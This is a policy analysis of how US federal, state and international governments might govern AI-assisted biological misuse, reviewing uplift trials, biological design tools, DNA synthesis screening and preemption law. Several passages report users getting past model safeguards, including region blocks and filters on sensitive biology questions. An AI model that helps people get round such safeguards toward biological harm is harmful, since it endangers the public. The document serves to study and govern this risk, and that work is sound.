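# Governing the misuse of AI models for biological harm: federal, state and international responsibilities

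## How AI-assisted biological misuse crosses borders and who holds power over it

Biological misuse means deliberately harming people with living organisms or the toxins some of them produce. Countries have worked against it for decades with treaties, criminal law and controls on dangerous materials. Advanced AI models change the problem because they can explain laboratory work and help plan and correct it, and some specialised models can design new molecules. The same abilities speed up drug discovery and vaccine research, so governments have to stop the harmful uses without seriously hindering the useful ones.

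AI-assisted biological misuse is harder to govern because the company that trains a model, the person who uses it, the firm that sells the materials and the people who fall ill can all be under different governments. Authority can also be split within a country, since in a federation the national government and the member states each hold part of the power to act. In the United States, Congress, the White House and the states all claim a say over AI and are now openly disputing how that power should be divided.

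### What a model adds

A model's contribution is usually called *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do towards a biological task with an AI model than without one. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. Uplift studies therefore compare people who have a model with people who have, for example, only the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts.

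The uplift depends as much on the person as on the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) compares likely users. Someone acting alone gains information and help with troubleshooting but still lacks practical laboratory skill. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. A laboratory insider has already passed the identity checks that would stop an outsider, so safeguards inside the model matter less. People with some university biology may well gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can tell a bad answer from a good one.

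Much of this is inferred rather than measured. Trials have so far found clearer gains from AI on computer tasks than in laboratory work, and experts still disagree on whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly speeds up people who already have the skills. This matters to legislators because refusals by consumer chatbots work better against novices than against trained biologists.

That chatbot is a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learns from a vast range of text and answers questions on almost any subject. A biological design tool, such as Google DeepMind's protein designer AlphaProteo, learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) borrows a distinction from the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink: language models lower the barriers to entry, design tools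 extend what skilled people can do, and the two together could "raise the ceiling of harm" while putting such harm within reach of many more people.

A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, but a biological design tool mostly handles sequences, which don't show whether the user is a vaccine researcher or someone intending harm. Chan and colleagues conclude that safeguards for design tools have to be outside the model, in the training data, the access rules and the checks on outputs.

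A few large companies, known as frontier developers, train the leading language models, but biological design tools are made around the world. One count that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. A separate survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Most of these tools are open-weight, meaning that their developers have published the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter a copy. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't monitor how the tool is used or recall it. A law for frontier developers therefore misses most design tools, and one country's law on design tools has little force over developers in the other 75.

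The distinction between chatbots and biological design tools is also becoming less clear. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, can now operate design tools and laboratory equipment for a user who gives instructions in plain language. Nobody has measured well how much this helps a novice. The risk may come from a combination of systems, such as one company's chatbot operating a design tool from a university abroad, but evaluators mostly test such systems one at a time.

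### From a design to a weapon

An AI-generated biological design can cause harm only if somebody makes the molecule or organism, tests whether it does what the software predicted, produces enough of it and uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing from the research office of the US Congress, notes that a design may have no practical value once somebody synthesises and evaluates it. Many designs do fail. A novel design is not necessarily dangerous either. Chan and colleagues treat designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, building a viable organism and building a harmful one as separate achievements. As of September 2026, they knew of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked.

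The physical work requires equipment, regulated materials and skills that people mostly learn in the laboratory. Researchers disagree about how long these obstacles will last. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening because of insiders, suppliers that don't screen customers, and open models that company safeguards can't reach. At least one analysis argues that people overestimate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, which manuals don't contain. Automated laboratories, which run experiments with little or no human participation, also weaken these obstacles. The trial evidence, at least, suggests that laboratory work remains the harder part for now.

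Physical steps are easier for a government to control because they happen in a particular place, whereas a conversation with an AI model can pass through three countries in a second and leave only a log. A machine, a rented room or a parcel of DNA has an address where some authority can inspect, license or seize it. Chan and colleagues single out DNA synthesis, which turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, as the natural place for a check between design and execution.

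### A case in six jurisdictions

Suppose that a frontier developer in California sells access to a language model over the internet. A user in a second state opens an account but connects through a server in another country, so the developer's records show a foreign customer. Over several weeks, the model helps the user plan the work and correct mistakes. The user orders synthetic DNA from a supplier in a third state, finishes the work in private and releases the result. People fall ill in a fourth state and then in Canada. The case involves four US states, Canada and the country where the server is located. The US federal government also has authority in the four states.

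The foreign server is a realistic detail. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that people had got round its safeguards, including those that block users from certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant any harm.

At every stage of the case, some authority could have intervened. The right-hand column below lists the governments with jurisdiction over the people or places involved, whether or not they have passed a law that uses it.

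| Stage | What could have prevented or limited the harm | Who has a hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's release | Tests for dangerous capability; stronger safeguards or a delay | California; federal government |
| Opening the account | A check on who the customer is, and where | California; federal government; the server's country |
| The conversations | Refusals; detection of a suspicious pattern; a report to the authorities | California; federal government |
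| The DNA order | Synthesis screening: a check on the sequence and on the customer | Supplier's state; federal government |
| The laboratory work | Licences for equipment or premises; a tip from a colleague or landlord | User's state; federal government |
| The release | Arrest before the act | User's state; victims' state; federal government |
| The first illnesses | Early detection; a warning to neighbours; treatment | Victims' state; federal government; Canada |
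| Afterwards | Tracing, prosecution, compensation | All of them |

Chan and colleagues drew up a comparable list by type of actor, from model developers and synthesis companies to funders and public-health agencies, and concluded that no single institution could do the job. Sorting by place also shows that the victims' state and Canada bear the harm but control almost nothing until people are ill. This is a *spillover*, meaning harm to people elsewhere from one jurisdiction's action or inaction. Information is scattered too. The developer has the conversations, the supplier has the order, and a hospital in the fourth state has the patients, and each piece may look innocent on its own.

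Small changes to the story would remove some of these chances. If the user had downloaded an open-weight model and run it at home, the developer would have had no account to check and no conversation to monitor. The only chance left would have been the decision whether to publish the model. Federal control over the laboratory work is also weaker than the table suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins.

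### The powers of Washington and of the states

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states or the people. Each state has a *police power*, a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. The user's state can therefore license laboratories and punish poisoners without pointing to a clause that permits it. Congress, by contrast, must base every law on a power the Constitution grants it. *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (Hickey, Adkins and colleagues, 2023) reviews the relevant powers.

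Congress's most consequential power here is probably its power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries. Under the Supreme Court's current test, this power covers the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it. A paid subscription to a model and a parcel of DNA that crosses a state line both seem well within its scope. It is less clear whether the power reaches work in a user's private laboratory. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, partly because possessing a gun there is not an economic activity. Ten years later, in *Gonzales v. Raich*, it let Congress forbid home-grown medical marijuana, reasoning that leaving it unregulated would undercut control of the interstate market. A federal rule on private work with dangerous DNA looks more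 like the marijuana ban, provided that Congress makes it part of a scheme to regulate the whole trade.

Congress can also attach conditions to the money it spends. When the money goes to states, the conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending, require nothing unconstitutional and not amount to compulsion. The Court allowed Congress to threaten 5% of a state's highway funds, which came to less than half a per cent of South Dakota's budget. In 2012 it rejected a threat to all of a state's funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which made up more than a tenth of most states' revenue. But a funding condition binds only those who take the money. For example, a DNA-screening policy that the White House released in November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers. If the user in the case has no such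 funding, the policy places no duty on them.

A treaty can expand Congress's power to legislate. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that protected migratory birds under a treaty, although lower courts had held that Congress could not pass a similar law without one. Justice Holmes wrote of birds that "yesterday had not arrived, tomorrow may be in another State", a description that also fits an epidemic.

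How far that power extends is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* describes a microbiologist who repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the mailbox and car doors of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor thumb burn, and the microbiologist was sentenced to six years in prison under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The majority did not decide the treaty question. It reasoned that Congress has no general power to punish crime, only a power to punish what falls under its other powers, and that courts should not apply a weapons statute to a purely local assault unless Congress clearly meant it to reach that far. Three justices would have held that the treaty power could not support the prosecution. An attack with victims in two countries is not purely local, so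 *Bond* would be little help to the user in the case. It might matter for a small, failed attempt that never left the user's own state, and a federal offence for AI-assisted misuse should state clearly whether it covers such an attempt.

Valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law when Congress intends it to. Over the past year, the main attempts to preempt state AI laws have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

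Federal supremacy also does not allow Washington to order state officials to run a federal programme. The Supreme Court laid down this *anticommandeering* rule in 1992, when it struck down a provision that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In 1997 it applied the rule to background checks on gun buyers, which Congress had wanted state law enforcement officers to carry out, even though the checks involved only minor paperwork. The Court reasoned that Congress could otherwise take the credit for a programme while state officials bore the cost and the blame. A 2018 decision extended the rule, so that Congress cannot simply forbid a state legislature to act, though it can still give companies a federal right that overrides state duties.

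In this case, Congress could not make California's officials inspect the developer on its behalf, or make the fourth state's health department run a federal surveillance scheme. It could pay them to do so, or send federal staff instead. Hickey and colleagues describe two other options. Congress can apply a general rule to a state that takes part in the regulated activity alongside others, so a rule for all laboratories could cover those at a state university. It can also require state courts to hear claims under federal law, which might one day include the victims' claims.

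As of December 2026, no federal statute gives any agency broad authority over AI, but several states, including California, have passed laws for frontier developers. A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, convenes in January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

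## Measuring how much AI adds to the biological threat

The greater the risk, the more governance it justifies. Delaying a model or making every customer prove who they are is probably worthwhile if chatbots add a lot to what a determined person can find online, but not if they add little. The most direct evidence is a laboratory trial that used models from 2025 and found no clear benefit to the people using them. Studies that tested people at a computer instead of in a laboratory have found large benefits.

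### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

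For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no protocols, and they were trained only in safety and in using language models. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The preregistered main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

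The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The team divided this task and three of the others into a total of 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far.

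Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that if the analysis is sound, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI makes no difference. The interval includes no effect, a fall of about a quarter in the chance of success, and a chance of success two and a half times as high. There is an 85.5% probability that AI helped to some degree, but it is unlikely to have made success much more than 2.6 times as likely. The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots made ordinary novices five times as likely to succeed at such tasks, but it does not prove that the chatbots were useless. For the whole core sequence,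 the estimated ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices finish the sequence without AI, the top of that range would mean that between 15% and 16% finish with it.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on its main outcome. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

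The interval also describes an average, so it sets no upper limit on what an unusually able participant, someone with a biology degree or anyone using a later model might gain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, but they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help.

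### What the forecasters got wrong

In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

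The experts mainly overestimated how many novices would finish at all, with or without AI. The trial gives much weaker grounds for rejecting their view of how much AI helps. They forecast that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's uncertainty interval for the core sequence. Their forecasts were for success in a well-stocked laboratory with consenting participants. Forecasting an attack would also require estimating how many people want to carry one out, and the trial provides no evidence on that.

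A METR author thinks the baseline may be as useful as the comparison. Researchers had disagreed about what novices can do unaided, and the baseline would make a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial easier to interpret.

### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

One explanation for the result is that the novices lacked the laboratory skill to succeed, whatever the chatbot told them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this explanation against the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND. They looked at one planning step, choosing the right materials and method for a core task. People do this step entirely at the computer, where a language model ought to be most useful.

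Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that only 29 people in the trial's AI group had worked from a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, which is about twice the rate implied by the trial's original count. By that count, 60 people requested materials for the task and 56 of them requested the right ones, which suggested that 44 people had a sound plan but failed at the lab work. However, many of the 56 had requested several items, including the right ones, and later used the wrong ones.

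They accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the lab work anyway. The 29 may also have been the more capable participants, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. Even so, much of the failure happened before any lab work began. Joe Torres, an author of the trial, said that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

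This matters for anyone relying on the trial today, because a new model can correct bad advice much faster than a person can develop hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. That is plausible, although a better answer in a test does not ensure that a novice would understand it and act on it correctly.

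Other findings from the trial suggest that advice was only part of the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became somewhat less confident in the models, while the group without AI became more convinced that a model would have helped.

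### Novices and models at the computer

Early studies based on paper exercises found little added threat from AI. Chatbots gave students in an MIT classroom exercise alarming answers within an hour, but controlled comparisons were less alarming. Chan and colleagues describe two of them. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. In a RAND exercise, attack plans written with access to a language model were no more viable than those written without it.

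More recent results look different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

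The ratio makes novices with AI sound more competent than they were. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. (Those rounded rates give a ratio nearer 3.4, which is within the interval.) The improvement would be serious if one right answer were enough to cause harm, but it would matter much less for a project that needs twenty right answers in a row.

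Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and novices with language models scored 28%. The latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Some of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer, but Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their study and concluded that users weren't getting the best results the models could give. A model's benchmark score can therefore greatly exaggerate what a novice will do with it today. It may be a better guide to what novices will do once someone builds an easier interface, or an agent that doesn't depend on the user asking the right question.

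A model's average accuracy doesn't show how reliably it solves a given problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports on Anthropic's benchmark of 99 problems with real biological datasets. Claude Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the problems that at least one human expert had solved and about 30% of those that no expert had. When it solved one of the harder problems, it usually did so in only one or two of five attempts. A novice may not know which of five candidate answers to keep, whereas an expert can test them and discard four.

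Evaluations of the newest models go beyond questions and answers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes from the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 in November. An outside firm had the model run a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms, from designing the experiment to recovering from mistakes, without human guidance once it started. OpenAI said it had no threshold yet for a worrying result. Separately, two experts in pandemic science used minimal, open-ended requests to try to get new ideas for biological threats from a version without safeguards. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or novel.

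*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a more alarming paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports widespread failures of biological safeguards in leading models and some potentially harmful outputs. It does not compare people with and without a model, so it measures weak safeguards and model capability rather than uplift. Its account of the physical work is also inconsistent. The abstract refers to designs the laboratory had physically verified, while the introduction says the team did not carry out the synthesis because of biosafety rules.

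### Evidence on biological design tools

The evidence on biological design tools is about what they can produce, with hardly any on how much more a given person can do with one. In the most striking result so far, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to generate complete genomes, sixteen of which yielded working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that these infected and killed their bacterial targets.

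That is a long way from a human pathogen, and skilled researchers did the work. Chan and colleagues describe later studies in which the output of such models failed to preserve important features of natural genomes, and only designs close to known sequences were viable. They add that limited novelty doesn't remove the safety concern. They also cite a detailed assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source and a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how freely available it was. Developers do not seem to have restricted access to the riskier tools more than to the others.

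### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers have had to decide on safeguards before this evidence was available. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classes a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Under the framework, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a High model. A model at the next level, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development.

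In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on its own, as High. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition and was acting as a precaution. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5, released that August. Participants in the Active Site trial were still doing their lab work when OpenAI made both decisions. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the High classification to all three models in the new family, including the cheapest.

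Anthropic uses two thresholds of its own, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026 it judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

In 2025 OpenAI treated its model as "High" because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice. The trial result was consistent with that uncertainty, because its interval included both no effect and a doubling. An official who reads "High" as a measurement will therefore overestimate what OpenAI knew. Acting as though the model would help a novice was a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but the rating does not estimate how likely an attack is.

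### Skill, materials and failed designs

Sceptics think all of this focuses too much on information. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that getting genetic material into cells doesn't by itself yield a dangerous virus. Someone has to notice that a delicate experiment has failed, work out why and fix it, and textbooks don't teach that. The person also needs materials and somewhere to work, and a new design may fail.

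The most detailed reply on skill comes from SecureBio. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that people learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, learn to follow a whole protocol in weeks to months, and learn to diagnose undocumented failures in years. They agree that diagnosing such failures is a real barrier, but think the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it.

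The trial supports each side on a different point. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about one in 17 participants completed all the core tasks. The trial lasted eight weeks, which is short by Jia and colleagues' timetable, so the low completion rate doesn't show what a patient person could do in a year.

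The argument about designs is strongest for novel pathogens and weaker for known ones, which nobody has to invent. Hindustan Times reports that two RAND scientists showed in December 2025 that commercially available models could help with an especially difficult stage of making a known virus. The argument about materials is harder to assess because the trial supplied them. How much protection the need to obtain materials gives depends largely on whether suppliers check their customers.

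The evidence that raises concern is less independent than it appears, because SecureBio had a part in several of the sources. It developed the virology test and published the essay on tacit knowledge, and its researchers worked on the transcript analysis and the paper by Zhang and colleagues. On the other side, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over its design. A government would want people with less of a stake in the argument to repeat this work, though these ties do not make the findings wrong.

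### Why the results disagree

The central estimate is 4.16 at the computer and 1.42 in the laboratory, and the intervals narrowly avoid overlapping, since the first starts at 2.63 and the second ends at 2.62. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, and these studies measured different things: accuracy on questions at the computer and success at physical tasks in the laboratory. Still, the direction of the difference makes sense, because a correct answer completes the computer task, while someone in a laboratory must still carry out the physical steps and can fail at any of them.

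Benchmarks also tend to suit people who already know the field, because experts write the questions in technical language. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* acknowledges that benchmarks built around figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. The company instead made a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw data.

Trained biologists may well gain more from AI than novices do, but no comparable laboratory trial has tested them. According to METR, such a trial would be difficult because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work would need closer oversight. The effect of AI has therefore been measured best in novices, who probably pose the least danger per person.

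Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the pace of new model releases. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way. The results appeared in February 2026, when the models it tested were already out of date. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models since. The evidence on physical work therefore comes from old models, while new ones have been tested almost entirely on computers.

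### What an official can infer

The likelihood of an attack depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. Uplift studies deal only with the success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice without AI has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Applying the trial's estimate for the core tasks would raise that to about 1.3 in 10,000, or 2.4 in 10,000 at the top of the interval. If chatbots also led ten times as many people to try, that would increase the likelihood of an attack far more, but no study has measured this effect. The trial offers only weak evidence of it. Participants with AI were more likely to start the tasks, but all participants were paid to attend.

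Officials can assume that mid-2025 models modestly increase a novice's likelihood of causing biological harm, from a base that is low but unknown. The increase is probably larger with 2026 models because their advice has improved, but nobody can yet put a defensible number on it. The effect could be larger still for people with some training, though the evidence for them is thinner.

Novice trials hardly measure how AI affects the severity of an attack. Helping a novice follow a known recipe makes an attack more likely, but it does not make the worst possible attack any worse. Making the worst case more severe would probably take skilled people with design tools. The bacteriophage work shows that this is a reasonable concern, but the lack of any published AI-designed human pathogen and the experts' verdict on GPT-6.2 suggest that it has not happened yet. Chan and colleagues note that countries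 and other well-resourced groups may gain relatively little from AI because they start from a high level, but that even a small improvement in their abilities could have larger consequences.

Officials can act before settling these numbers, because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. METR's author argues that a company that keeps control of a model can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial shows they are too weak, and that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. That reasoning doesn't apply to an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall, so the same uncertain evidence justifies more caution before publishing one than before offering a model through the developer's own servers. The five novices completed the core tasks without AI, which is a reason to control dangerous materials however much AI adds to the threat.

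## Deciding what belongs to the nation and what to the states

Some government has to act on whatever AI adds to the biological threat, and a federation has to choose which level. Economists' rule of thumb, as Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) summarise it in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, is to give each issue to the most local level of government that can manage it and that bears all the effects of its own policies. A town can run its own swimming pool because the people who pay for it are mostly the people who swim in it. An epidemic that starts in one state can kill people in others, so at least some of the work of preventing it belongs at a higher level of government.

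It is harder to say how much of the work the federal government should do, because spillovers between states are only one consideration. Some tasks need secrets or specialists that only one level of government has, and some are cheaper to do once than fifty times. States can often act sooner than Congress and try out different rules. Voters need to know which level of government to blame for failures. A single national regulator's mistakes also affect the whole country.

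### Who pays for a rule and who benefits

Suppose that a safety rule for frontier developers costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion biological disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A thousandth of $1 trillion is $1 billion, so the country gains five times what it pays. (These figures are only illustrative.)

Now suppose one state considers passing the rule alone. It would bear 11.5% of the loss, roughly California's share of the US population, so its residents would gain $115 million a year from the rule. The other $885 million of benefit would go to people who can't vote there. If the state's residents also paid the full $200 million cost, they would end up $85 million worse off, and a legislature that looks after its own residents would reject the rule.

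The costs of a state's rule can also fall outside the state, because a frontier developer can pass them on to customers everywhere. If 70% of a $200 million cost falls outside the state, its residents pay $60 million for a benefit of $115 million, so the state adopts the rule.

In that case, the state makes the right decision for the country. But suppose that 95% of the cost falls outside the state and that the rule cuts the chance of disaster by only 0.01 percentage points. The country would gain $100 million and pay $200 million, so this is a bad rule. The state would still pass it, because it would gain $11.5 million and pay only $10 million.

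In general, if a state receives a share *b* of the national benefit *B* and pays a share *c* of the national cost *C*, the rule is worthwhile for the state when *bB* is greater than *cC*. It is worthwhile for the country when *B* is greater than *C*. The two conditions always agree only if *b* equals *c*. A state that pays a larger share than it receives will regulate too little, and one that pays a smaller share will regulate too much. With the $200 million rule and the $1 trillion loss, the country as a whole needs the rule to cut the yearly risk by at least 0.02 percentage points. A state with 11.5% of the loss needs the following:

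| Share of the cost that residents pay | Their yearly cost | Cut in yearly risk at which they break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | 0.174 percentage points |
| 30% | $60 million | 0.052 percentage points |
| 11.5% | $23 million | 0.020 percentage points |
| 5% | $10 million | 0.009 percentage points |

Legislators do not really calculate like this. California's law for frontier developers could be a sign that its residents bear little of the cost, or its legislators could have had other reasons for passing it. The calculation is more useful for identifying which states are likely to overreach. California is home to most of the leading developers, so it stands to lose jobs and tax revenue from a bad rule. A large state with many AI users but no developers would lose much less.

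The example also assumes that one state's rule protects everyone. That is plausible for a rule on developers, since a company is unlikely to build a safer model for California alone. But it is wrong for synthetic DNA, because a buyer turned away by a supplier in a strict state can try a supplier in a lax one. The strict state's rule then gives little protection, however much the state is willing to pay, and only a rule that covers every supplier can prevent this.

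### Secrets, specialists and duplicated work

Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, argue that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate the safety of AI models. They wrote about SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause a mass-casualty attack. They doubted that a state with a $60 billion budget deficit and government pay scales could hire the people to oversee such complex technology. They also pointed out that state legislators have no access to classified intelligence, and so can't properly weigh safety against the cost to an industry that matters to national security.

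Secrecy is a stronger reason for federal oversight in biology than for most other AI risks, because judging whether a model's answer would help a weapons programme may require classified knowledge. But only part of the work involves secrets. A state official needs no security clearance to check whether a company published its safety plan or ran the tests it promised. A federal agency could also give a state the result of a sensitive test without sharing the evidence behind it.

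Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, expect federal agencies to attract technical specialists far more easily than states can. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs thousands of scientists, and few states could afford anything similar. For AI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and sets standards. But Fu and Phillips-Robins judged in 2025 that the United States was well behind Britain's AI Security Institute in technical capacity. The federal government's potential advantage over the states depends on funding from Congress.

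Separate state rules could also duplicate work. Developing a frontier model costs a great deal at the start and comparatively little for each extra customer, and the product is much the same in every state. Fifty separate evaluations would therefore mostly repeat one another, and conflicting duties would be worse. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a complaint from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Rules on biological misuse could conflict in a similar way if one state required developers to keep suspicious conversations for investigators and another required them to delete the same records for privacy.

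In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg replies that the most contested state laws cover only a few very rich companies, for which the cost of compliance is "a rounding error". He has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation. The laws are too new for this to be strong evidence that they don't, but he is probably right that frontier developers can afford to comply. A university group that publishes a biological design tool couldn't comply with fifty sets of rules so easily.

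### Speed, experiments and the lone regulator

States have been quicker than Congress to pass laws on AI. At the panel Keith covered in December 2026, a state legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed about much else, but none expected comprehensive federal legislation within a year. Weinberg notes that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began.

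Ball and Rozenshtein suggest that Congress may have deliberately chosen not to regulate models for now. They point to a 2024 proposal by a bipartisan group of senators, which called for $32 billion for AI research but asked committees only to work out when developers should have to test models before release. That reading is harder to defend today because the White House's later AI Action Plan included federal evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks, so the executive branch, at least, has not decided to leave the matter alone.

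Passing a law quickly is also different from reacting quickly. If evaluators discovered a dangerous ability in a model already on sale nationwide, one federal order would reach every user sooner than fifty state orders. But a local health department will usually see the first patients before federal officials do.

If states try different rules, Congress can copy the ones that work, but it is easier to tell which rules work for some harms than for others. A state that changes its rules on online fraud can count complaints a year later. But a state will probably not see an AI-assisted epidemic whether or not it requires safeguards, so state experiments are unlikely to show whether a rule prevented an attack. They can still show what the rule costs, whether companies comply and whether their incident reports are useful.

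Ball and Rozenshtein's most fundamental objection to state regulation is about accountability. Most AI companies are in California, so its legislature could set the balance between risk and innovation for the whole country, although most Americans cannot vote for it. But people in other states also have no vote on whether California fails to act, and they would suffer most of the resulting harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so California, which had the most to lose from an excessive rule, did not impose it.

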